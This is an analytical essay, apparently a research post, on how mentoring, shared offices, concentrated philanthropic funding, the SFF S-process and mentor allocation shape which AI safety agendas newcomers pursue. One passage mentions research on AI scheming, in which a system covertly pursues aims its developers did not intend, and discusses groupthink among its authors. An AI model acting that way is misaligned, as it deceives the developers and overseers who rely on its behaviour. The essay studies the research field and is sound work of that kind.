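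The benefits of good mentoring can also take years to appear. For about ten years after graduation, students of the future prizewinners averaged fewer citations a year than the comparison students, 28 against 37, but then overtook them. Anyone choosing between the two groups by their early papers would have picked the wrong one, and those who run fellowships judge people after a few months. Researchers who expect transformative AI within five years may reasonably reply that they cannot wait ten for these benefits.

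### Who enters a subfield when its leader is gone

Influential scientists also affect people who never work with them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to subfields of the life sciences when a leading researcher died early. The timing of such a death has little to do with how promising the subfield is, so it provides a natural experiment on how a leader's presence affects the subfield.

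Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 such deaths. Afterwards, the leader's collaborators published much less in the subfield, while non-collaborators published more, by 8.6 percent on average in the working-paper version. Many of these non-collaborators were new to the subfield. They drew on a different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues found that intellectual, social and resource barriers all impeded these outsiders, which points to a broader cause than leaders blocking their papers and grants. The outsiders entered only those subfields that were less hostile to foreign ideas. A close group of former collaborators could therefore keep a subfield closed after its leader had died. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

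The 8.6 percent increase is modest, and citations are not proof that the outsiders' direction was better. The drop in collaborators' papers was also a loss. The lesson for AI safety is that a subfield can seem to have attracted everyone with something to contribute even though some people have stayed away because of who leads it.

### Offices and friendships in AI safety

AI safety has much more of the closeness that these studies describe. The field is concentrated in the Bay Area and London. According to Transformer, a publication about AI funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, researchers and funders live and work in a handful of buildings in a few cities. Transformer also reports that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without several close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Some people in the overlapping effective altruist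 and rationalist circles live with, date and talk online to almost no one but other researchers.

Transformer uses the evaluation group METR as an example. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it hired people who had worked for Coefficient Giving and other organisations linked to effective altruism. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. When the article appeared, Christiano was head of safety at a US government AI centre. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such ties in good faith, but the article notes that these ties still create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

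Ties of this kind can determine which projects go ahead. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd recalled Icecone, a workshop that Lightcone Infrastructure ran from December 2021 to January 2022. He thought that without it he would probably have struggled to make the connections and good impressions that helped MATS expand. He also named three shared offices, Constellation, LISA and FAR Labs, as "high-value spaces" frequented by grantmakers and by people whose taste in research is influential. He argued that founders without access to these offices need more help.

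Kidd's story is about getting support rather than changing one's mind. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, later became one of the sharpest critics of how MATS had developed, so the contact did not bring the two organisations to the same view. But who gets support affects what later arrivals can study. If a workshop helps one training programme expand, thousands of applicants will choose from that programme's agendas, and someone with an equally good plan who missed the workshop may never get started. A researcher who shares an office with grantmakers can also hear which ideas excite them before writing an application.

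Closeness among researchers may also affect how they interpret results. In 2025, Summerfield and colleagues warned about this in research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. They compared it to research on ape language some 50 years earlier, when insularity and confirmation bias had led scientists astray. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they wrote that most papers on scheming came from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that expected very powerful AI soon. They saw an "ever-present risk of researcher bias and 'groupthink'". The reporter Sigal Samuel stressed in Vox that they wanted more careful claims because they took the danger from AI seriously.

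The warning concerns both selection and influence. People who fear rogue AI are more likely to study scheming, and may then read ambiguous behaviour as a sign of it. Working among others with the same fear could make this worse, since nobody there has a reason to suggest a more ordinary explanation. Five papers by overlapping authors should therefore count as fewer than five independent findings, though this does not show that any particular result about scheming is wrong. Laboratories could test for the bias by giving the same transcripts to people with different expectations, without telling them which behaviour the experimenters hoped or feared to see.

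Some researchers also see little need to look for outside opinions. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about why safety researchers outside universities did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. One reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." They also said that they did not know how to write such papers and were too busy. Academics who work on language have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream venues.

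Academics were partly responsible for the separation. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Alignment researchers had good reason to set up their own offices, forums and funding when universities would not take them seriously.

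### What closeness is good for

Defenders of the arrangement point first to speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. This is a strong argument against waiting for peer review but a weaker one for sharing a building, since a researcher in Nairobi can read a preprint or forum post as soon as one in Berkeley can. Sharing a building helps more with unfinished work, such as a failed experiment that nobody will write up or an idea that takes ten minutes at a whiteboard to explain. The Paris evidence supports this. Among laboratories that collaborated, becoming neighbours made them 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the most highly cited quarter of its field.

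Hiring people they know also spares employers the work of vetting strangers. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for his new team, Dovetail, told Transformer that an unknown applicant is "literally a random person from the internet", and that hiring someone he already knows is much easier. This helps a small team with no personnel department. The disadvantages fall mostly on applicants who know nobody and on the field, which ends up with fewer unfamiliar ideas. Altair has little reason to consider either when he has a post to fill.

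Not everyone in the field got their views from its founders. Stuart Russell, who founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, knows the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky well but differs from them on many details. Another researcher has described starting work on AI safety before reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, while knowing about Yudkowsky's institute and disliking its approach. This person brought different intuitions from numerical computing, where one has to plan for errors that never quite reach zero. These cases show that people can enter the field by routes other than the community's reading list, but not how common those routes are. Even this researcher began thinking about the subject in detail only while working with Christiano and others, and learned a great deal from them.

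### How far the findings carry over

The tendency of new neighbours to become collaborators probably carries over to AI safety, because people cannot work with someone they have never met. Gradual convergence in what people read probably carries over too, though its size is harder to guess. AI safety researchers already follow the same forums and often know each other's work, so they resemble the Paris laboratories for which sharing a building made no clear difference to collaboration. On that reasoning, moving an established interpretability researcher from one safety office to another would have little effect, while seating her among computer security specialists or psychologists could have a much larger one.

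MATS fellows may well shift faster than the Paris laboratories did, especially on questions they had never considered before they arrived. The laboratories were established groups with equipment, students and research programmes of their own, and their reading took two years or more to change. MATS ends sooner than that, even with its longest extension. But newcomers have no research programme to give up, and the students in the entrepreneurship class changed their career plans after contact with a mentor in a single course.

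The findings about leading scientists are harder to apply to AI safety. Life scientists depend on laboratories, journals and grant panels that their seniors help to run, whereas anyone can post an argument about AI on LessWrong. But a few philanthropic funders pay for much of the independent work in AI safety, so outsiders may have more trouble getting funding than biologists do. An established researcher's move to another agenda would be a similar but less drastic natural experiment. If new people then entered the old agenda with different methods, that would suggest that some had stayed away while the researcher was there.

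People in AI safety move to Berkeley partly to be near those they agree with, so reporting and personal recollections cannot show whether the people around them influenced their views. MATS could run a simple test by assigning fellows to houses at random and asking everyone to rank the main agendas in the first and last weeks. If fellows moved towards their housemates' first-week rankings more than towards those of people in other houses, influence would have to be the cause, because the housemates were assigned by chance. With about 120 fellows and less than three months, the test would detect a large effect but could easily miss one as small as the effect in Paris.

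## How concentrated AI safety funding is, and whether funders follow one another

Suppose the graduate finishes her fellowship with a research plan that no mentor offers, and five funders reject it. The plan may be weak, but the refusals may also not reflect five independent judgements. One funder may hold so much of the money that the other four could not have paid for the work anyway. All five may have asked the same well-known researcher about her. Or four may have refused because they heard that the first had.

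Different evidence would support each of these explanations. If one funder dominates, it will account for a large share of spending, and many organisations would close without it. Funders who trust the same people will share advisers, referees and evaluators, and will tend to agree even when none of them knows what the others decided. Copying is harder to detect, because two funders who back the same project may each have seen independently that it was good. The best evidence would come from projects that one funder narrowly accepted or rejected. If a second funder then supported far more of the accepted ones, it would probably be following the first.

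### The largest funder's share

Manifund, a platform where people post funding proposals publicly, covers thirteen funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) as of 1 November 2026. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest and gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
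|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100M | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | 2% |
| Five smaller funders | $17M | $53M | 3% |

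Coefficient gave about 72 percent of AI safety funding in 2025 and expects to give about 54 percent in 2026. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which here is the sum of each funder's squared share. Ten equal funders would score 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and a single funder would score 1. AI safety funding scored about 0.54 in 2025 and would score about 0.33 in 2026. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 0.18. Dividing 1 by the index gives how many equal funders would be just as concentrated, about 1.8 in 2025 and 3 in 2026.

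The 2026 figures are partly forecasts, and some are uncertain. The billion dollars is Coefficient's planned spending on catastrophic risks, including pandemics as well as AI. Its public grant lists for 2026, together with three large grants that Manifund found missing from them, came to about $527 million by November. Using that figure instead, Coefficient's share would be 38 percent and the index 0.21. The $527 million is surely too low, because the year was not over and Coefficient often publishes grants late. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants. If its $250 million is left out and the billion is kept for Coefficient, Coefficient's share would be 62 percent and the index 0.42. The index falls from its 2025 level in each of these cases, but the size of the fall is not yet known.

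Some funders that are counted separately also share a source of money. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, one of the five smaller funders, so some dollars are counted twice. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its main 2026 round, and he offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. If those sums are counted with Coefficient's, the share rises to 56 percent and the index to about 0.35. The overall change is small, but the overlap matters more to an applicant who turns to SFF because Coefficient refused her.

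Many of these donors could also lose money at the same time. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), the founder of Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who started SFF's funding, are both heavily exposed to AI. The OpenAI Foundation and donors who work at AI companies obviously are. Chen asked several people how likely AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One said the AI model Claude had estimated 10 percent, but that they would have guessed higher. In September, Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked a possible $40 billion a year in future giving to two stock market listings. Having thirteen funders offers little protection against a fall in AI shares if most of their wealth depends on those shares. One of Chen's commenters replied that safety funding might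 be worth much less anyway if AI companies lost that much value.

### How one funder divided its money in 2024

Funding can also be concentrated by research area. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that 68 percent of the $28 million in Open Philanthropy technical safety grants recorded for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarking. The remaining $9 million or so went to interpretability, robustness, forecasting, training programmes and everything else. Grants for work other than evaluations fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024.

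The analysis covers only part of 2024. The $9 million recorded is about 83 percent of the projected $11 million, which suggests that the data ran to about October. The analysis took a few hours and usually classified a grant by its name alone. Most of the evaluation money came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models, so the 68 percent may reflect the timing of that call more than a lasting preference. Some 2024 grants were probably missing because Open Philanthropy added grants to its database late.

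Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. In 2026 it announced more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which is best known for AI control, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The Redwood grant alone is more than twice the total counted in the 2024 analysis. Nobody appears to have repeated that analysis for 2025 or 2026, so the current split between agendas is unknown.

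It is also hard to tell from a grant's name what research it funds when the money goes through an intermediary. Open Philanthropy's *our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* mentions its support for MATS, Astra, LASR Labs and ERA, whose graduates work on interpretability, evaluations and loss of control. A grant to MATS counts as field-building, but MATS's advisers and mentors decide which agendas the money supports, so the funder in effect defers to them.

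### Whom funders listen to

Few people decide where this money goes. In March 2026 a grantmaker who was moving from Coefficient to Astralis estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 with programme leaders and advisers included. The grantmaker spent twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Manifund's staff figures for the thirteen funders add up to 140, but they include people in operations and communications. Of those, 75 work at Coefficient.

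Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, documented in unusual detail how contact with AI safety people changed his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that the organisation deliberately gives a lot of weight to the judgement of a few individuals. A longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the details.

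Karnofsky first heard the arguments about AI risk in 2007 from people who later joined the effective altruism movement. He enjoyed the subject but felt unqualified to judge it. Since hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the arguments, he deferred to experts he had mostly not met, assuming they had good objections even if he did not know what they were. By 2012 he had guessed at one objection, that future systems might work as tools that answer questions instead of as agents that act on goals. He published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute that year that relied partly on this distinction.

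After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning and got the impression that their colleagues had no strong objections but had not taken an interest. In 2014 Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made much the same case as Yudkowsky's institute had, and Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead the book attracted a lot of favourable attention, Stuart Russell agreed that the central problem was real, and none of the critics used Karnofsky's argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that no field contained the experts he had been waiting to hear from.

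He also considered whether his friends had swayed him. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute and then joined Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle was a factor, "though a relatively minor one". People are not very good judges of such influences on themselves, and he had always found this community's style of argument appealing, so some selection was involved too. But his account is more convincing than a simple story of being won over by friends, because he had predicted how experts would react, and these contacts gave him evidence that he was wrong.

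It also led Karnofsky to give more weight to arguments that interested effective altruists and less to a lack of expert endorsement. Open Philanthropy began to fund the community's growth, with Beckstead in charge. A newcomer who sees that the largest funder and many researchers agree about AI risk should not treat their views as independent, because some earlier researchers persuaded the funder, which then paid for more researchers. Karnofsky left in April 2024, according to Coefficient Giving, so his essay is evidence about how the funder's interest began, not about how it chooses grants now.

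Funders today consult some of the same people. Five of the fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons, including Yudkowsky and Oliver Habryka, were also among the 18 people SFF named in 2025 as able to approve its fast grants. SFF kept about 22 others anonymous, so the overlap may be larger. Caleb Parikh, another Lightcone evaluator, has run both the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and each fund put about $2 million into Lightcone's first round. Schmidt Sciences' AI safety advisers include Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, and JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

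These overlaps show that funders have access to some of the same opinions, but not how often those opinions decide a grant. Some overlap would be hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists. An applicant whom one of these people dislikes could still lose her chances with several funders at once, without any funder knowing about the others.

### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

SFF has tried to keep its evaluators' disagreements alive. Habryka, Tallinn, Andrew Critch and two others developed its S-process, short for "simulation process". A typical round goes as follows:

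1. Applicants fill in a form, which also puts them forward for a fast Speculation Grant.
2. The funders agree on four to twelve evaluators, called recommenders.
3. For each application they assess, recommenders draw a curve showing how much good another dollar would do. They set the value of the first dollar and the amount beyond which more money would achieve nothing.
4. Recommenders read one another's notes, discuss the applications and adjust their curves.
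5. Each funder draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how much money they would trust that person to direct.
6. Software hands out the money in small steps. Each step goes to the recommender whom the funder values most at that point, and then to the project which that recommender values most.
7. The funder reviews the result and has the final say.

For example, a recommender might have $100,000 to direct. She values the first dollar for project A at 10 points and the first dollar for project B at 5, and the value of another dollar to either project falls steadily, reaching zero once that project has received $100,000. The first $50,000 goes to A. Another dollar for A is then worth 5 points, the same as the first dollar for B, so the software divides the remaining money to keep the value of another dollar equal for both. A ends up with about $67,000 and B with about $33,000.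 A second recommender who thinks both projects are worthless can send his own share elsewhere but can't block these grants.

One enthusiastic recommender is enough to get a project funded. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the fund had twelve recommenders in 2025, with six in a main group, three in a group focused on fairness and three in a group focused on freedom. They recommended $1,014,000 for the research organisation PIBBSS, of which $1,002,000 came from the freedom group, $12,000 from the main group and nothing from the fairness group. A committee that required a majority would probably have turned PIBBSS down.

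SFF also creates an artificial recommender by averaging all the recommenders' curves, which helps projects that many of them like moderately. This average accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for the research group FAR AI. Its share of all recommended money rose from 10 percent in 2025 to 16 percent in 2026, so agreement among recommenders counted for somewhat more. But the three-person freedom group still directed about half of the 2026 money, at least eight times what SFF had planned for that group.

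The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants reward people for predicting what others will think. About 40 people, called Speculators, have budgets averaging around $500,000, and any of them can approve a grant alone. Only applicants who receive one of these grants are guaranteed a place in the main round, and the fund says over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. A newcomer with an unusual idea therefore needs to convince only one of the 40 Speculators.

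But each Speculator's future budget depends on the next round's recommenders. In an example from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025), Alice has $200,000 and gives $50,000 to an institute. The recommenders later judge that her grant did as much good as $33,000 would if every dollar were spent as well as the round's best dollar. Tallinn has decided to pay back three times that value, so Alice's remaining $150,000 grows by $99,000 to $249,000.

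Suppose Bob also starts with $200,000 and gives $50,000 to something that the recommenders value at only $10,000. He gets $30,000 back and has $180,000. If both repeat this for four rounds, Alice will have $396,000 to give and Bob $120,000. This works well if the recommenders have good judgement, because it moves money to people who spot good projects early. If Bob is right and they are wrong, it takes money away from the person whose judgement the group most needs. SFF tells Speculators that they may still back projects the recommenders are unlikely to value, but they lose influence by doing so.

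### What went wrong in the 2026 round

The S-process keeps opinions separate only if recommenders have time to form their own. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from the 2026 round complained that SFF had promised about 30 hours of work and then required much more. There were about 200 proposals, up from about 120 a year earlier, and each recommender had to evaluate at least 50. Thirty hours would have allowed at most 36 minutes for each proposal. The recommender read no application in full, and said that recommenders often worked from AI summaries. Recommenders with so little time may naturally rely on a colleague's notes or an applicant's reputation.

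The same recommender described one clear case of influence. A colleague's curves had implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the colleague changed the curves for some applicants after the recommender disagreed. Someone who thought they might be that colleague commented that the original figure had made more sense in context, but endorsed the criticism. SFF's staff disputed several details. For example, they said that recommenders had divided the proposals among themselves. The recommender still thought that SFF's decisions achieved over half the value that a better system could have with the same money.

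A more serious dispute concerned who could stop a grant. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process, may refuse to handle grants it considers harmful. For 2026 it asked a panel of nine organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC had worked with these organisations or recommended them for funding before. SFC first told recommenders that the panel could approve or veto grants, then said this was a mistake and that the panel only gave advice.

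SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted in September that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC did not go ahead with some applications that recommenders wanted to fund. After announcing the results, SFF withdrew a recommendation to one researcher over his public statements. The round's recommendations still totalled $63 million across 115 grants, more than twice the upper end of the original estimate.

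An established organisation may well know best whether a proposed project in its own field could do harm, but it may also be judging a rival or a friend. SFC keeps each organisation's answers private but usually tells recommenders and Speculators how many were for and against. Those who see the count may then move towards the majority, as the Zurich students did when they saw their group's average.

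### Whether funders copy one another

There is little direct evidence on whether AI safety funders copy one another's decisions. No published study appears to compare how similar projects fare after one funder accepts some and rejects others, and grantmakers have written little about how much other funders' decisions influence them.

Funders could copy one another through several channels. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* reports a simulation of where another $5 million would have gone in the 2025 round, so that outside donors could make those grants. Coefficient advises other philanthropists and is expanding that service. BlueDot offers to introduce the projects it funds to Coefficient and Longview. A donor who uses such help may be following another funder's judgement or only looking for projects worth investigating.

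In one small case, an Open Philanthropy employee told Chen that his post about projects in need of money had brought an Arb Research review of AI safety to the funder's attention. Open Philanthropy planned to add $5,000 to the roughly $10,000 the project had already raised. This case does not show that Open Philanthropy skipped its own assessment.

Some funders openly make their decisions depend on each other. In 2025 SFF recommended about $9.7 million of its $34.3 million as matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors give too. Tallinn offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on condition that others matched it. Astralis and Macroscopic are jointly offering about $10 million through Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Such a grant may carry two funders' names but rest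 on a single investigation.

Funders also have a reason to avoid projects that others already fund. The critic of SFF wrote that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient's grants, is often happy for other donors to avoid organisations it already funds fully and to support good projects that it won't fund. A donor who acts this way becomes less likely to back a project once Coefficient has accepted it. If many donors do this, their grants will vary more than their opinions do.

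Lightcone Commons may reduce dependence on any one funder while increasing reliance on the same evaluators. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a version of the S-process that any large donor can join. Donors who want to fund the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets, and they can see most evaluations before committing money. They may bring their own evaluators, but Habryka estimates that a donor without a trusted one needs about 10 hours to choose among those on the platform, compared with about 50 hours to assess projects directly. Most busy donors will presumably choose an evaluator from the platform. If six of them pick the same one, a graduate seeking funding will have six potential funders who all rely on the same judgement.

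Researchers could measure some of this with existing records. SFF's software stores every edit that recommenders make, so SFF could compare their curves before and after they read each other's notes. Manifund's database of more than 4,900 grants could show how often one funder's grant follows another's. But the database does not include rejected applications, so it could not separate copying from shared good judgement. To tell them apart, two funders would have to compare their borderline cases.

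### Several large funders or one

Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, argued in 2026 that two funders of Coefficient Giving's current size would be better than one twice as big. He thinks concentration is best judged by whether another funder could replace the main one if it withdrew, and that for many organisations none could. One programme officer's uncertain decision can then determine whether an organisation survives. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" If that is common, a dominant funder influences research plans before anyone applies for a grant.

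Lewars adds that a single funder's blind spots become the whole field's, that a scandal or a loss of wealth could damage everyone at once, and that one organisation is unlikely to be good at judging both $100,000 and $100 million grants. He runs an advisory business and a small fund, which he acknowledges gives him a conflict of interest. He also concedes that new funders would compete for scarce staff, sometimes pay twice for the same work, and probably make worse grants at first.

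The objection he takes most seriously is the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, a harmful project goes ahead if just one mistakenly approves of it. Suppose each of ten funders independently has a 5 percent chance of backing a harmful project. The chance that at least one will back it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. But having several independent funders also makes good projects more likely to be funded. If each has a 60 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, the chance that all ten will reject it is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent.

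| Independent funders | At least one backs the harmful project | All reject the good project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% |
| 3 | 14% | 22% |
| 5 | 23% | 8% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.6% |

If good and harmful projects are equally common, going from one funder to three is worthwhile unless the harm from a harmful project is more than about four times the benefit from a good one. Going from three to ten is worthwhile only if the harm is less than about 0.8 times the benefit. These thresholds rise if good projects are more common, as they probably are, but the first few additional funders still bring most of the benefit. This fits Lewars's proposal for a handful of large, professional funders rather than a hundred. He also notes that a lone funder can make a harmful grant too, and has no peer to talk it out of it.

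The calculation assumes that funders judge independently. If all ten instead followed the same adviser half the time, and that adviser made mistakes at the same rates as they do, the chance that they all reject the good project would rise from 0.6 percent to about 30 percent. The chance that at least one backs the harmful project would fall from 40 percent to about 23 percent. The ten funders would then be little better at getting good projects funded than two or three independent ones.

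Lewars thinks funders can limit the curse by sharing information and taking each other's objections seriously. But a funder who gives way whenever others object will no longer fund good projects that others have wrongly rejected, so it makes sense to save this caution for grants that could do serious and lasting harm. SFC consults its panel only about grants with disputed risks, although its confusion over vetoes shows how easily advice can end up blocking a grant. Habryka gives Lightcone's donors and evaluators no way to block one another, which protects unpopular projects but also lets a harmful one go ahead with a single backer.

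Who the new funders hire may matter as much as how many there are. Lewars accepts that new foundations would add little variety if they hired people with the same views, and suggests recruiting outside effective altruism, for example among the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. Few of these professionals could judge an interpretability proposal alone, so they would need technical advisers. A sixth funder would improve the graduate's chances most if its advisers were people the first five had not consulted.

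## How research effort is spread across agendas, and the rise of mechanistic interpretability

If newcomers follow their mentors, and mentors and funders listen to the same few advisers, most research should end up in a handful of agendas. Two counts from late 2025, one of papers and one of people, give a rough idea of whether it does.

### How many agendas the field has

Arb Research sorted technical safety work from the year to 30 November 2025 into agendas and listed papers and posts for 74 of them. The lists have 772 entries, though some items appear more than once. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts people instead, assigning the 604 technical staff at 67 active organisations to 17 categories. It is also the source of the earlier estimate of about 1,100 full-time workers.

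| Area | Papers and posts | Share | Full-time staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% | 100 | 17% |
| Theory, including agent foundations | 65 | 8% | 12 | 2% |
| Multi-agent work | 62 | 8% | 11 | 2% |
| AI control | 22 | 3% | 11 | 2% |
| Everything else | 238 | 31% | 348 | 58% |

The two sources divide the research agendas differently, so small differences between the columns mean little. In both, interpretability is well ahead of AI control, the graduate's other option.

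The method that converted thirteen unequal funders into about three equal ones also works for agendas. Arb Research's review lists 74 agendas, which are as concentrated as 42 equal ones. The review also groups them into seven broad areas, which are as concentrated as 4.5 equal ones. McAleese's 17 categories are as concentrated as 5.3 equal ones.

The figures of 42 and 4.5 describe the same 772 entries, but the higher one counts two branches of interpretability as no more alike than interpretability and agent foundations. That is misleading if both branches would fail for the same reason, and researchers on one of the smaller theoretical agendas in the review think they have found such a reason. Tools for reading or steering a model's internals are designed for AI that runs as linear algebra on graphics chips, and they might not work on, say, brain-like hardware. If so, a change of hardware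 could undermine most of the 14 interpretability agendas at once. For a newcomer who wants to know how many approaches the field has that could fail independently, four or five is a better estimate than 42.

The count of people also has problems. McAleese estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. He put each organisation in a single category, so all 40 people he counted at Anthropic appear under interpretability, and all 30 at Google DeepMind appear under miscellaneous research, even though that company has an interpretability team. If only half of the 40 at Anthropic worked on interpretability, that agenda's share would fall from 20 to 17 percent.

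The number of staff who train companies' models to behave well is a bigger uncertainty. Arb Research calls this work "iterative alignment" and guesses that more than 500 people do it "in some sense", but lists only 18 papers and posts for it. Adding 500 people to McAleese's count would raise iterative alignment's share to 45 percent of the total and cut interpretability's to 11 percent. The effective number of categories would fall from 5.3 to 3.8. The field may therefore be more concentrated than it appears from its publications, and concentrated on work that few fellowship applicants would think of as an agenda.

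Both counts also leave out some work. The table excludes governance and other non-technical work. Arb Research admits that its review mostly captures problems that people can already write papers about, so it probably misses someone who spent the year on a problem too vague for a paper. A commenter whose team's work was in the review also found invented titles in one entry. That is a reason to check the review's details, but three faulty titles hardly affect a total of 772.

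### The gap between safety and ethics

A field can also lack variety because its members seldom work with outsiders. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined how often safety researchers write papers with people in AI ethics, who study harms such as bias and unfair treatment. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled a paper pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list. About 45 percent of the papers were pure safety, 46 percent pure ethics and 9 percent mixed.

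They then linked authors who had written together. By their measure, 83.1 percent of the links stayed within one community, more than when they shuffled the labels at random. They also looked at chains of co-authors, in which each person has written with the next. Of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, only 16.9 percent were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels.

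The abstract's most striking claim, that 5 percent of papers are responsible for more than 85 percent of the connections between the safety and ethics communities, is weaker than it sounds. The detailed results are about authors rather than papers, and 88.1 percent of the shortest chains between the communities pass through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4 percent. Nearly all of this concentration therefore arises because a few people write with a great many others, and it would exist even if safety and ethics researchers mixed freely.

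The 83.1 percent is also hard to interpret, because more than half the authors in the network had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller left out anyone with only one paper in the collection, which removed 78 percent of authors and presumably most newcomers. Their collection of conference papers also excludes preprints and the forum posts where safety researchers do much of their arguing.

Even if done perfectly, the study would not measure how varied research is within safety. Its 83.1 percent figure would stay the same if every safety author switched to interpretability but kept the same co-authors. The figure does suggest that a newcomer who joins a safety group is unlikely to hear an ethics researcher's objections from a colleague.

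### From a fifth of projects to more than a third

Mechanistic interpretability is a useful case for studying herding because it grew quickly and one of its leading teams later changed course. MATS's *Summer 2023* reports that about a fifth of that cohort's projects were on it. In the next cohort, winter 2023–24, 37 percent of fellows' presentations featured mechanistic interpretability and 52 percent featured interpretability of any kind, according to MATS. The fairest comparison is therefore a rise from about 20 to 37 percent in half a year.

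One mentor, Neel Nanda, accounts for a good part of the winter figure. He started with 30 trainees and kept 10, in a cohort of 63 fellows. By another measure, 44 percent of the cohort's research was on interpretability, equivalent to about 28 fellows, so he supervised more than a third of them. MATS was short of money, and its leaders decided how many fellows each mentor could take. If they had given five of Nanda's places to mentors in other areas, interpretability's share would have been about 36 percent. A cohort's mix of topics therefore depends on a few decisions about places as well as on what newcomers think.

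Interpretability was also fashionable among new organisations for a while. Of the ten active interpretability organisations that McAleese lists, six were founded in 2024, making up 40 percent of the new technical organisations he lists for that year. None of the five he lists for 2025 works mainly on interpretability. If each had had a 40 percent chance of choosing it, as in 2024, the chance that none would do so would have been about 8 percent. That hints at a turn away from interpretability, but five organisations are too few to be sure, and the count stops in September.

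By then MATS planned to reduce what it called interpretability's "dominance". In its review of the winter cohort, it noted that a programme with about 60 fellows, in a field of about 500 technical researchers, might unintentionally steer the whole field by supporting too many mentors of one kind. MATS's *Winter 2025* confirms that interpretability's smaller share a year later was deliberate.

In spring 2024, interpretability was still the most popular research area among both the 1,331 applicants and the 54 potential mentors whose interests MATS had details of. The later fall in its share of places is better evidence of what the programme's leaders thought than of what applicants believed.

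### Explanations for its popularity

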